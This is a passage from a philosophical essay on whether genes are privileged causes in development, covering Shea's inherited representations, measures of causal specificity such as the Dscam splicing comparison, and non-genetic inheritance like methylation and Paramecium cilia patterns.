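Maynard Smith describes an experiment that illustrates the difference. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring put the mouse version of *eyeless*, the gene that sets off eye formation, into fruit flies. When they activated it in a developing leg, a fly's compound eye grew there, not a mouse's eye. The gene's codons stood for the same amino acids in the fly as in the mouse, but the kind of eye that grew depended on the cells in which the protein acted.

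Maynard Smith interpreted the gene as sending the signal "make an eye here". The signal works because the genes for building eyes have sequences that respond to it. If that is a message, it contains nothing about how to make an eye. A defender of gene privilege can fairly answer that the fly's other genes account for much of the difference between the two eyes. But those genes, too, code for proteins or affect when cells make them, and no table pairs collections of proteins with eyes as the codon table pairs codons with amino acids.

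Behaviour is even further removed from the genes. A mallard's genes affect its preference for the mallard call through the proteins of its voice organ, the sounds it makes in the egg and its experience of hearing them. Gottlieb changed this preference by silencing the embryos, though every codon in their DNA still stood for the same amino acid. In *Genes, Genomes, and Codes*, Keller notes that "genetic code" can mean either the mapping to amino acids or a supposed mapping to traits, and warns that confusing the two makes biologists seem to have achieved more than they have.

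### Shea's inherited representations

Shea wants an account that connects genes with whole traits without implying that everything with a function is a message. He starts from the work of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who placed a representation between a producer and a consumer. The consumer is a system whose function is to respond differently to different representations, and its responses succeed when the world is as represented.

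He applies this to the larvae of certain African horseflies, which turn into pupae in muddy pools. Before pupating, a larva drills two spirals in opposite directions through the mud, marking out a cylinder around itself. When the pool dries up, cracks in the mud run around the cylinder instead of through the pupa. The larva drills before any cracks form, so it cannot be responding to them.

In Shea's analysis, selection favoured a genotype because larvae that had it drilled spirals, and this benefited them because the mud would crack. The genotype therefore acquired two contents, a description that the mud will crack and an instruction to drill spirals. The description is false if the pool never dries, and the instruction goes unfulfilled if some disturbance prevents the larva from drilling. The genotype keeps both contents even in these cases, something correlation could not allow. Neither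 content implies that the genotype would lead to drilling in every environment, so Griffiths's worry about the "gay gene" does not apply. Shea's account also does not require a one-to-one match between genes and traits. A gene may affect dozens of traits, but its content depends only on the few for which selection favoured it.

The consumer is harder to find, because each larva has only one genome and so never responds to a range of genomes. Shea answers that development responds to a range over the history of a lineage, in which many different genomes have led to many different traits. He adds the demanding condition that the system must have evolved to pass on whatever traits selection favours, and not just to produce some particular trait. He cites the machinery that proofreads DNA and the error-resistant genetic code as evidence that DNA meets this condition.

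The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that producers and consumers of this sort correspond to real mechanisms. In Shea's account, the producer is natural selection acting on a population, and the consumer is the developmental system as a whole. A ribosome clearly reads RNA, but nothing in an embryo reads a description of a limb or checks that the left leg matches the right. And when a bacterium divides, no daughter cell exists beforehand to receive the message. The philosopher Arnon Levy concludes that describing such processes as sending and reading messages is only a useful metaphor.

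This objection is strong against the claim that embryos literally read their genes, but weaker against the claim that selection has shaped DNA for transmission. Shea needs the second claim to separate some developmental resources from others. He thinks the horsefly case also requires the first claim, because something must explain how a larva comes to match conditions it has not yet met. A developmental systems theorist could answer that selection explains why larvae drill, that a study of their nerves and muscles would explain how, and that these two explanations are enough. It is not obvious what would be left for information to explain.

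### Which other causes qualify?

Shea's condition excludes most of the standard examples in developmental systems theory. The table applies it to several of them. Only resources that pass the test in the last column carry inherited representations.

| Resource | Has it an evolved role in development? | Can changes in it persist down a lineage? | Did it evolve to pass on favoured traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
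| DNA | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Chemical marks on DNA and its packaging | Yes | Some can | Probably, in some cases |
| Children's exact copying of adults | Yes | Yes | Plausibly |
| Habitat imprinting in thrushes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Membranes in the egg | Yes | Some can | Unlikely |
| Substances that lay out a fruit fly's body | Yes | No | No |
| Empty shells used by hermit crabs | The crab's use of them has | No | No |
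| Air temperature | No, though some responses to it have | No | No |

A mother fruit fly puts proteins and RNA into her eggs, and differences in their concentration set up the basic layout of the offspring's body. No fly develops normally without them. But if an experimenter alters these substances, the change lasts only one generation, because the offspring's own genes determine what they put into their eggs. Habitat imprinting does pass a change down the generations, as the parkland thrushes may have shown. But each new habitat preference replaces the last one, so a lineage cannot accumulate adaptations in this way.

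Human imitation is the most surprising candidate for a non-genetic cause that carries instructions or meaning. Children who watch someone get a reward by a roundabout method copy the unnecessary steps, even when they can see a quicker way, whereas chimpanzees leave those steps out. Children's habit of copying them seems to appear between the ages of three and five. Some practices, such as a way of preparing food, have benefits too slow or irregular for any individual to notice, so only faithful copying will preserve them. Shea suggests that selection may have shaped this habit to preserve such practices. It could also have evolved for other reasons, such as fitting in with a group, so imitation is a weaker case than DNA.

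Air temperature fails for a different reason from membranes. A crocodile egg has an evolved response to it, but nothing evolved to produce it. A burrow that keeps a seabird's eggs at a steady temperature is a partial exception, since the bird dug it for the chick. But burrow-digging evolved to provide shelter, not to make chicks resemble their parents.

A producer may not be necessary. The biologist Eva Jablonka argued in 2002 that an environmental signal has semantic content if the organism uses it in the right way. Water fleas offer some support for this view. If an experimenter adds chemical traces of predators to a predator-free tank, the fleas may grow armour they do not need, and it seems natural to say that the chemicals misled them. Error would then require an evolved consumer but no evolved producer. On Jablonka's view, temperature can carry meaning for a crocodile egg, and informational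 parity extends much further than it does on Shea's.

Even Shea accepts that organisms get useful information from their parents besides inherited representations. Some plants adjust their seedlings to the local conditions in which the parent grew, and stressed mother rats have pups that are unusually reactive to stress. He regards these effects as signals about current conditions, separate from the system that transmits what selection has favoured over many generations.

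Shea offers his weaker version of parity, on which only some other resources share the special role of genes, as a friendly amendment. To accept it, developmental systems theorists would have to give up their opposition to genetic information and any claim that crab shells and gravity have the same standing as DNA. They would gain a definite reason to deny that only genes carry meaning. The chemical marks are the best evidence that other resources carry it too, but using them this way requires showing that selection shaped them for transmission, which is harder than showing that they sometimes pass to offspring.

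### From program to generative model

None of this explains how the order of bases in DNA is related to the shape of an animal. Around 1960 Maynard Smith tried to measure the information in an adult's form. He proposed dividing a picture of the organism into black and white squares, enlarging the squares until the pictures of identical twins matched, and then counting the squares. He soon saw that by this method a plain black circle contains as much information as the *Mona Lisa*, although a short formula can draw the circle. Physical processes also produce many simple shapes by themselves, so genes may need to fix only a few quantities, such as the rates of chemical reactions. He concluded that the genome is a recipe and not a blueprint.

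Many biologists have preferred to call the genome a program, a term that Mayr and, separately, Monod and the geneticist François Jacob introduced in 1961. Parts of the comparison are apt. The philosopher Ronald Planer treats each gene as a conditional instruction to make a particular protein if certain molecules are present. One gene's product can help switch another gene on or off, so these instructions form networks. But Planer denies that they amount to a computer program, because nothing in the set of instructions determines where to begin or end.

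In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose replacing all these comparisons. Parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building, and a program suggests explicit steps in a fixed order, but biologists find neither such a correspondence nor such steps in the genome. Mitchell and Cheney also think the developmental systems view of the genome as one resource among many is too vague to model. They instead compare the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a kind of artificial neural network that learns to produce new examples of something, such as pictures of horses.

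The network's encoder turns each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder produces an approximate copy of the picture from them. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. Because the list is so short, the network has to use regularities that horses share. Each latent variable is a range of probable values, so decoding values drawn from these ranges gives new pictures of horses. In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome holds the latent variables and the developing embryo is the decoder.

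Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compressed the connections of an artificial neural network into a much smaller "genome". The network they generated from this genome performed well before any further training, which illustrates how a short sequence could underlie a complex innate ability.

The comparison also helps explain how breeders regularly change one trait without disturbing the rest, even though most traits depend on many gene variants and most variants affect several traits. In some networks that generate faces, no single latent variable stands for age or glasses, but changing several variables in a particular combination alters one of these features without altering the others. Combinations of gene variants may work in the same way.

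Mitchell and Cheney also claim that indirect encoding makes organisms more robust and better able to evolve than a direct description would, but this claim is less secure. *The Cost of Becoming* (2026) compared direct and developmental encodings in evolved robots. The developmental encodings produced more varied adults, but small changes to a genome had larger effects, and combining parts of two genomes worked poorly. Robots are not embryos, but the result suggests that indirect encoding does not automatically produce robustness, which may have to evolve separately.

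Taken literally, the analogy with a generative model counts against restoring a privilege to genes. A horse's latent variables specify which horse to draw, while most of what the network has learned about horses in general is in the decoder. A decoder trained on faces would turn the same numbers into a face, much as a mouse gene in a fly's leg produced a fly's eye. If the embryo is the decoder, much of the information about how to build an animal is outside the genome.

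Mitchell and Cheney reply that the genome also encodes the machinery that decodes it. They describe the genome both as a set of latent variables and as a network with its own weights, although in an autoencoder these are different. They add that the proteins and chemical marks in an egg come from the activity of the mother's genes. That is largely true, but the mother's genes acted in a cell that she had also inherited, and tracing the process further back never reaches a genome that worked without a cell.

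Mitchell and Cheney also allow that the genome and the fertilised egg *together* might be the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part, but they maintain that the genome is "distinctive" as a store of information about the organism's form. The main support for this is that an evolving lineage can accumulate changes in its DNA far more readily than changes in the other contents of its eggs. But this repeats Maynard Smith's argument about selection, which applies equally to any other resource that evolved to transmit what selection favours. They list as an open question how much of development results from the physics of cells and tissues without genetic direction.

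## Is DNA a more specific cause than the rest of the cell?

Even if genes carry no messages, they might still be a special kind of cause. Several philosophers defend this view using James Woodward's theory of causation, which holds that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. An intervention is a change to X from outside that affects Y only through X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not bring one on, so the barometer reading does not cause the storm.

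Nearly everything involved in making a protein passes this test. Changing the order of bases in a gene changes the RNA that the cell copies from it, and without polymerase the cell makes no RNA. Under Woodward's theory, both the gene and the polymerase are therefore causes, which fits Millean parity. To reject this parity, a defender of gene privilege has to find some deeper difference between causes and background conditions.

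### Causes that actually vary

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, looks for this difference in what actually varies within a population, which can be any collection of things, such as the flies in a laboratory or the molecules in a cell. As Weber sets out the definition, X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if it meets four conditions:

1. X causes Y, in Woodward's sense.
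2. Y actually varies in the population.
3. X goes on causing Y in the same way whatever values the other factors take there.
4. Variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. Individuals with the same X have the same Y, giving everyone the same X would remove the differences in Y, and no other factor that varies in the population affects Y.

A cause that accounts for only part of the variation in a population is *an* actual difference maker. A cause that doesn't vary in the population, or whose variation makes no difference there, is only a potential one.

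At any moment, a bacterium contains many RNA molecules with different sequences. The genes it is copying also differ in sequence, but its polymerase molecules all have the same structure. If all those genes had the same sequence, so would all the RNA, whereas exchanging one polymerase molecule for another would not change the RNA sequences. The genes are therefore the actual difference maker for those sequences. Waters thinks biologists mean this when they say that DNA determines a sequence, and that they are describing a fact about the cell, not just their own interests.

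Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that there is a fact about which causes are actual difference makers once someone has chosen a population. But that choice picks out the effect to explain and also limits the values that each possible cause can take. In one of Waters's examples, fruit flies in an experiment differ in eye colour because they carry different variants of a single gene. Eye colour may also depend on a protein that every fly in the experiment has. If some flies lacked the protein, it would be an actual difference maker too. Northcott concludes that the gene's special status depends partly on the investigator's choice of flies.

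This seriously limits what Waters can show about development. For example, temperature can be the actual difference maker for sex among crocodile eggs in different nests. Waters's distinction is real, but it picks out genes in some populations and temperature in others, as someone who rejects a division of causes into two kinds would expect.

Stegmann raises a different objection, based on cases where nothing varies. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA, whose only base was uracil, to an extract of broken-up cells. The extract produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. Neither the RNA molecules nor the chains varied in sequence, so there was no actual difference maker. Nirenberg and Matthaei nevertheless described the RNA as the template for the chains.

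Waters could reply that Nirenberg and Matthaei had also tried other RNAs, including all-adenine and all-cytosine RNA, and got no chains from them, so the RNA was the actual difference maker across those trials. Stegmann answers that in further trials they kept the same uracil RNA and varied the amino acid. Only the tube with phenylalanine produced a chain, so the amino acid was the actual difference maker there, yet they did not conclude that amino acids determine the sequence. Weber adds the natural case of cells that develop into red blood cells, which at some stages make only haemoglobin.

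*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters by arguing that the 1961 experiment is no real counterexample, because genes often vary in populations outside the laboratory. That variation may explain why biologists usually pay attention to genes. But Waters also wanted to say what it means to "determine" a sequence, and what the RNA does in one tube can't depend on what is in the other tubes. Waters accepts that, on his view, DNA might look like mere "scaffolding" for making RNA in a single case. It seems better to say that the RNA in the tube determined the chain because a different RNA *would have* led to a different chain.

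### The dial and the switch

Woodward's notion of causal specificity, introduced in 2010, concerns what would happen to an effect if its cause were changed. He explained it with a radio. The tuning dial gives fine control over what a listener hears because different positions bring in different stations. The on/off switch affects whether the radio plays, but not which station. A cause is specific in Woodward's sense if it has many possible states, each state leads to only one state of the effect, few lead to the same one, and together they can produce most states of the effect. In the ideal case, the states of the cause and effect match one to one.

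On this account, DNA is like the dial because different DNA sequences lead to different RNA sequences, and polymerase is like the switch because changes to it mostly slow down or stop the copying. In plants and animals, splicing agents also vary and affect which RNA a cell ends up with, so DNA isn't the only actual difference maker there. Waters answers that DNA is by far more specific than splicing agents.

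However, Weber points out that too many causes qualify if specificity is the only test. The adaptor molecules that match codons to amino acids don't normally change. But if someone could change which amino acid each adaptor carries before each step in building a protein, they could make any protein of a given length from a single RNA, even one made only of uracil. The adaptors would then be just as specific as the RNA, yet biologists regard them as part of the machinery that translates the sequence. Waters can exclude them because they hardly ever vary in living cells, but that means relying on actual variation again, with the difficulties it brings.

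### Measuring specificity

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity. Supplementary Online Materials*, replaced these comparisons with a number. For a cause C and an effect E, specificity is

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

The hat on C means that its value is set by intervention, not merely observed. H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect before we know the value to which C was set, and H(E|Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference between them is mutual information calculated from interventions instead of observations, which makes the measure directional. A protein's sequence carries information about the RNA it came from, but altering the finished protein does not alter the RNA, so the protein's specificity as a cause of the RNA is zero.

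Griffiths and colleagues illustrated the measure with a small model. A cell has one of four equally likely DNA sequences, and polymerase is either present or absent. The cell makes the RNA that matches its DNA if polymerase is present, and no RNA otherwise. If polymerase is present half the time, the probability of no RNA is ½ and the probability of each of the four RNA sequences is ⅛, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Setting the DNA leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because polymerase may or may not be present. Setting the polymerase also leaves 1 bit on average, because its absence leaves no uncertainty and its presence leaves 2 bits. Each cause therefore has a specificity of 1 bit.

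If polymerase is always present, DNA has a specificity of 2 bits and polymerase has none. The same calculation works for other proportions.

| How often polymerase is present | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well-defined until each of its states is given a probability. The table supports this, but DNA and polymerase tie in its second row partly because there are only four sequences. With 1,024 equally likely sequences and polymerase present half the time, DNA would score 5 bits, while polymerase, which has only two states, would still score 1 bit.

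DNA and polymerase do different things, even though they tie on this measure. The polymerase's bit measures its control over *whether* the cell makes RNA, while the DNA's bit measures its control over *which* RNA the cell makes. If an investigator counted only cells that make RNA, polymerase would have no specificity. The measure compares amounts of control over one effect, and the result depends on how finely the investigator describes that effect.

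### Thirty-eight thousand proteins from one gene

In real cells, alternative splicing provides a more serious rival to DNA. The extreme case is the fruit-fly gene *Dscam*, which codes for a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them recognise one another. Four of the exons in its RNA come in 12, 48, 33 and 2 alternative versions, and splicing keeps one version of each, so there are 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 possible proteins.

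Griffiths and colleagues compared DNA and splicing in this gene and in two other cases. "DNA" in the table means differences in which gene a cell is using, not new mutations.

| Case | Genes | Variants per gene | Specificity of DNA | Specificity of splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dscam* in the neurons of one fly's brain | 1 | 38,016 | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Human relatives of *Dscam* | 2 | 3 | 1 bit | 1.6 bits |
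| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules | about 100 | about 150 | 6.6 bits | 7.2 bits |

DNA scores zero for specificity in the fly because every neuron has the same *Dscam* gene, so any difference between two neurons' versions of the protein comes from splicing. In the vertebrate case, 100 genes with 150 splice variants each give 15,000 possible products. Picking out one of them takes 13.9 bits, of which 6.6 come from the choice of gene and 7.2 from splicing.

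These results are awkward for Waters, who had relied on DNA being much more specific. They also concern development directly, because a theory of development has to explain differences between the cells of one animal. But the splicing figures are upper limits. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, objects that Griffiths and colleagues set out to measure actual variation but treated all the splice variants as equally common because they lacked data on the real frequencies. If 90% of the *Dscam* molecules in a fly's brain were of one variant and the rest were evenly spread, the figure would fall from 15.2 bits to 2.0. Splicing would still score higher than DNA, which would remain at zero. Among the vertebrate genes, where the two scores are close, unequal frequencies could easily reverse the order.

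### Weber's biologically normal variation

Weber thinks causes should be compared over a range of variation between what actually occurs and everything that is physically possible. Better data on actual variation would not satisfy him, because he thinks it changes too much from one population to the next for systematic comparison. Counting everything physically possible is no better, since it includes adaptors that change at every step.

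Weber borrows an idea from the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. A student who fails a test after a night of drinking would not have failed if she had stayed sober. She would also not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, but nobody gives the lion's absence as the cause of her grade. People pick out causes by considering alternatives worth taking seriously. Weber suggests that in biology these are the alternatives that "biologically normal" interventions could bring about. The change such an intervention makes must be one that natural processes could also produce with a non-negligible probability, and it must be compatible with the normal functioning of the rest of the organism. A mutation in a single base can meet both conditions, but rewriting the genetic code at every step in making a protein meets neither.

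Griffiths and colleagues had argued that splicing machinery also changes as species evolve, so its normal variation should be greater than that seen in any one population. Weber replies that such changes would not add variants of a given gene. The machinery cuts RNA where it recognises short signal sequences. If it evolved to recognise different signals, the same RNA would be very unlikely to contain a complete set of them, so it would not be cut. This argument is convincing about the signals, but it is less clear that the existing signals allow only the known combinations, because some cells can also skip an exon. Even if a fly could leave out any of the four variable exons in *Dscam*, though, the number of proteins would rise only to 64,974, or 16.0 bits.

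Weber considers a DNA coding sequence of 999 bases, which specifies a protein of 333 amino acids. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20³³³ possible proteins. If all are equally likely, the specificity of DNA is 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits. Weber prints 1,441.6, a small error that doesn't affect the argument. The assumption of equal odds matters slightly more. If every codon that specifies an amino acid were equally likely instead, amino acids with six codons would turn up more often than those with one, and the figure would be about 1,378 bits.

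Weber recognises that no lineage could ever produce more than a tiny fraction of these proteins, so his main argument counts only those that differ from the original by amino acid substitutions at two sites. There are 333 × 332 ÷ 2 pairs of sites and, by his count, 20 × 20 ways to fill each pair. That makes 22,111,200 variants, or about 24.4 bits, well above the 15.2 bits for splicing in *Dscam*.

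This count is a little too high. It includes the original amino acids among the 20 options, and it ignores that changing one base can turn a codon into at most nine others, so not every substitution is possible. Two single-base changes in 999 bases yield at most 4,486,509 different sequences, or 22.1 bits, and fewer different proteins. DNA's figure is still higher than splicing's, but the next table shows how much this comparison depends on allowing two changes rather than one.

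| Single-base changes allowed | DNA, 999 bases | DNA, 6,000 bases (about the length of *Dscam*) | Splicing of *Dscam* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 bits | 15.2 bits |
| One | at most 11.5 bits | at most 14.1 bits | 15.2 bits |
| Two | at most 22.1 bits | at most 27.3 bits | 15.2 bits |

If only one change to the DNA sequence is allowed, splicing scores higher than DNA even when the coding sequence is as long as that of *Dscam*. Weber (2017), in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, makes the choice of range more explicit by ranking possibilities by how many changes they require. Two substitutions take two mutations, whereas producing the same protein by altering the adaptors would take at least four interventions, because each adaptor would have to be changed back for the cell to read the rest of the RNA normally. This is a good reason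 to treat the adaptors differently from DNA, but not to rank splicing below DNA, since a fly produces its *Dscam* variants during normal development without any mutation. Weber claims only that DNA is the most specific cause at some levels of possibility, and he is right, but splicing is the most specific cause at others.

### Are the variants equally probable?

Weber's figures, like those for splicing, treat all variants as equally probable, which is far from true of new mutations. In humans, a given base has roughly a one in 100 million chance of changing between parent and child. A sequence of 999 bases therefore has about one chance in 100,000 of containing a new change, and about one in 20 billion of containing two. If DNA's specificity were calculated from these probabilities, new mutations in one generation would contribute only about 0.0003 bits, because the child's sequence would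 almost always be the same as the parent's. Variants already present in the population would add more, though a gene with two variants could add at most 1 bit.

Weber says that two mutations could "surely" occur within a few generations. They could in a large population of bacteria, but they almost certainly would not in any one human family. In his follow-up paper he leaves out probabilities, because they are hard to estimate, and counts the possible values of each cause. This has some merit, because specificity is supposed to capture the kind of fine control that a radio dial gives over the station, even if its owner never touches it. But Weber's definition of a normal intervention required a non-negligible probability, which is how he excluded the adaptors. So he needs probability to decide which variants count, and then treats a variant that just qualifies as equal to the most common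 one.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. The measure correctly identifies splicing as the more specific cause of the difference in *Dscam* proteins between two neurons in a fly's brain, even if the variants are unequally common. It is also right to pick out DNA when the question is which proteins a lineage could make after two mutations. Once an investigator has specified the population, the effect, the range of each cause and the probability of each value, the comparison is a calculation that no longer depends on anyone's view about parity. But the calculation can't settle whether to study a lineage or a brain.

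### From proteins to traits

All these comparisons are about molecules only a few steps away from DNA. In *Causal selection in context*, Farrell argues that such comparisons come out differently when the effect is a developed trait, such as an adult's size. Biologists then sometimes single out a genetic cause that is not specific, such as the sickle-cell mutation, which explains an illness although it involves only two versions of a gene. They also sometimes single out a specific cause that is not genetic, such as the language a child hears. The world has about 7,000 languages, and which of them a child learns to speak depends very closely on which the people around the child speak, whatever the child's genes.

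Farrell concludes that specificity does little to explain why so much of biology is about genes. She suggests that genetics succeeded for various historical and technical reasons, and that philosophers then came to see specificity as a mark of a good explanation because genetics dominated the examples they studied. This account is plausible but needs historical evidence, though her point about traits holds even if the account is wrong.

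Embryologists draw a contrast similar to that between the dial and the switch. They call a cause "instructive" if it affects what a complex process produces, and "permissive" if it merely allows the process to begin. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, takes up Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify this distinction. The presence of a single protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, but such a cause needs little specificity. If we consider only whether the fly gene *eyeless* is active in a patch of tissue, the gene has two states and its specificity is at most 1 bit, however elaborate the resulting eye.

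Weber has since described another property that specificity misses. In *Coherent Causal Control*, he argues that biologists single out insulin because it adjusts many processes in ways that fit together. It makes various organs take up sugar from the blood, promotes the production of fat and slows its breakdown. A cause can have this property even if it works like a switch. His other examples, from development, include substances whose concentration indicates a cell's position in an embryo, and genes that give each segment of a fly its character. The property is therefore not limited to genes, since hormones such as insulin have it too.

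### Two properties in one number

Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, thinks the concept of specificity is itself the problem, so agreeing on populations and ranges would not solve it. She argues that specificity combines two properties that can vary independently. "Repertoire" is how many values the cause and the effect can take, and "connectedness" is how closely those values match one to one. A light switch has a very small repertoire, with two positions and two results, but perfect connectedness. It is therefore one of the least specific causes or one of the most specific, depending on which property counts for more.

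The 2015 measure doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it gives the same score to devices that offer different kinds of control. An ordinary light switch scores 1 bit if both positions are equally likely. A knob with four positions also scores 1 bit if two turn the lamp on and two turn it off. So does a switch with two positions and four possible colours of light, if one position gives red or orange at random and the other gives green or blue.

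The measure's formula averages over all the values an intervention might set, which is why DNA's score in the polymerase model rises from 1 bit to 5 when the number of sequences goes from four to 1,024. Ferreira Ruiz also says that the measure ignores the range of the cause because it uses only the one value that an intervention sets, but this is mistaken. Her other criticism still holds, since two causes can have the same score for different reasons. Reporting the entropy of the cause and of the effect alongside the score would distinguish the three lamps. The entropies of cause and effect, respectively, are 1 bit and 1 bit for the ordinary switch, 2 and 1 for the knob, and 1 and 2 for the coloured light.

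DNA has a much larger repertoire than splicing if two or more mutations are allowed, but its connectedness to proteins is imperfect because several codons stand for the same amino acid. Splicing has better connectedness in *Dscam*, where each of the 38,016 ways of splicing gives a different protein. Ferreira Ruiz asks what anyone should conclude when each of two causes is ahead in one respect, and there seems to be no general answer. One could decide that repertoire matters more, as Weber in effect does when he simply counts possible values, but that decision needs its own defence.

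She also observes that a difference in degree may not satisfy either side. A defender of parity can say that DNA and splicing agents have the same causal property in different amounts, while an opponent can say that the amounts are what matter. Weber suggests replacing the old division between parts of the cell that carry information and parts that do not with a continuum of more and less specific causes. This rejects causal indistinctness, the claim that genes and other factors contribute in the same way. But it also gives up the idea that developmental causes fall into two fundamental kinds, which Griffiths and Gray argued against in 1994.

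## Is anything else inherited the way genes are?

The splice variants of *Dscam* in a fly's neurons are lost when the fly dies, whereas a mutation in the gene can pass to the fly's offspring. This suggests another argument for privileging genes, based on inheritance rather than events inside a single cell.

1. Selection produces complex adaptations by accumulating many small changes over many generations.
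2. Changes can accumulate only in something that passes them on faithfully and can take a very large number of forms.
3. Of everything that parents pass to their offspring, only genes meet both conditions.
4. So genes have a role in evolution that no other developmental resource shares.

Griffiths and Gray describe a cruder version of this argument, in which only heritable variants matter to selection and biologists assume that the mechanism of inheritance is genetic. The argument above doesn't rest on that assumption, because experiments can test its third step.

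Nobody disputes that cells inherit more than DNA. A liver cell divides into two liver cells, even though the body's nerve cells have the same DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012, revised April 2026) points out that daughter cells also inherit a pattern of gene activity, which animals need to maintain different tissues. The dispute is about whether anything similar passes from an organism to its offspring, and whether selection can build on it.

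### Limited and unlimited heredity

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry compared ways of passing on variation. They observed that a process has heredity only if, when a variant B replaces A, it then produces more Bs. Fire does not meet this requirement. It can light other fires, but how a new fire burns depends on its fuel, not on whether a match or a lighter started the first one.

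They also distinguished limited from unlimited heredity. Zachar and Szathmáry (2010), in *A New Replicator*, quote a definition on which something with limited heredity can exist and replicate in only a few stable states, while something with unlimited heredity can do so in a practically infinite number. Szathmáry later compared the number of possible states, S, with the number of individuals in the population, N. He classed heredity as limited if N is greater than S, because the population is then large enough to contain every variant, and as unlimited otherwise.

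On this definition, the same molecule can have unlimited heredity in a small population and limited heredity in a larger one. Five bases of DNA have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, so their heredity is unlimited in a population of 500 and limited in one of 5,000. But even a short sequence can have unlimited heredity in a very large population. Seventeen bases have about 17 billion possible sequences, more than the number of people alive, and ordinary genes are far longer.

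The main non-genetic candidate for gene-like inheritance is methylation, the attachment of a small chemical group to a base in DNA, usually cytosine. Methylation leaves the order of bases unchanged, but heavy methylation near the start of a gene often silences it. Many of these chemical marks sit where a C precedes a G, a pair that reads the same on both strands. When a cell copies its DNA, the old strand keeps its marks and an enzyme adds matching ones to the new strand.

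Cell surfaces can also pass on a pattern. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, swims by beating about 70 rows of tiny hairs called cilia. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn described cells in which some rows faced the wrong way. The cells' descendants kept the reversed rows through hundreds of divisions, and breeding tests ruled out a genetic difference. The reversal persists because new cilia-bearing units form next to old ones and take on their orientation.

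Some biological structures can form without such a guide. Müller and Müller (2024), in *A “poly-matter network” conception of biological inheritance*, recall experiments in which purified protein and RNA reassembled into infectious particles of tobacco mosaic virus in a test tube. The arrangement of a *Paramecium*'s surface must depend on more than its parts, since cells with the same genes can keep different arrangements.

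| What passes on | Possible states |
|---|---|
| One methylation site | 2 |
| 20 methylation sites, each free to vary | 1,048,576 |
| The same 20 sites, if only the number of marks matters | 21 |
| One row of cilia | 2 |
| 70 rows of cilia, each free to face either way | about 10²¹ |
| 10 bases of DNA | 1,048,576 |
| 999 bases of DNA | about 10⁶⁰¹ |

In a table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inheritance Systems*, Jablonka and the biologist Marion Lamb classify the range of methylation marks as "unlimited", and that of inherited cell structures as limited one at a time but unlimited for the cell as a whole. The number of possible states supports them, since twenty independent methylation sites have as many states as ten bases of DNA. But we can infer little from that number about what selection could do with the states. For example, reversing a row of cilia makes it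 beat the wrong way, and no combination of reversed rows will give the cell a new enzyme.

To correct the count, we can follow Zachar and Szathmáry, who treat two variants as equivalent if selection cannot sort them better than chance. This is usually true of two codons for the same amino acid. If a gene's activity depends only on how many of its 20 sites carry marks, a million patterns reduce to 21, and if the gene is either on or off, they reduce to two. The same correction removes most of the 10⁶⁰¹ DNA sequences, but the rest can still specify about 10⁴³³ different proteins.

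The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply from Jablonka and Lamb based on genes that make a protein that keeps the same gene active. A daughter cell that receives enough of the protein keeps the gene on. One such loop has only two states, but a cell can contain many loops, and 20 independent ones would have over a million combined states. The reply is right about the number of possible states, but they are useful only if they are copied reliably. If each loop has a 99% chance of surviving a generation, all 20 survive one generation 82% of the time and ten generations only 13% of the time. A lineage would usually lose a successful combination before selection could add much to it.

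Human language is a much stronger rival to DNA. Speakers can replace one word without changing the others, make sentences of any length, and pass on instructions they never carry out. The encyclopedia therefore classes language with DNA as a system of unlimited heredity. So the third step of the argument is false for humans if it covers everything parents pass on. But language is exceptional, and a defender of gene privilege can restrict the claim to other species, or to traits such as thumbs.

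### A flower that Linnaeus called a monster

Yellow toadflax flowers normally have a clear top and bottom, and only the lowest of the five petals has a spur that holds nectar. In 1744 Linnaeus described a form in which all five petals look like the lowest one, which makes the flower radially symmetrical. He named it *Peloria*, from the Greek for "monster".

In 1999 plant geneticists at the John Innes Centre in Norwich traced this difference to *Lcyc*, a gene that is normally active in the upper part of the young flower. The gene was silent and heavily methylated in the radial plants, although the only sequence change the researchers found that was specific to those plants was a single base beyond the coding region.

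The geneticists crossed a radial plant with an ordinary one, then crossed five of the offspring with one another. Five of the 39 grandchildren had fully radial flowers. Because the grandparents' copies of the gene differed by a single base, the geneticists could tell which grandparent each copy came from. All four radial grandchildren they tested had two copies from the radial grandparent, while all 16 ordinary ones had at least one copy from the ordinary grandparent. One would expect this pattern if the methylated gene had passed down intact, but not if methylation had appeared afresh in some of the grandchildren.

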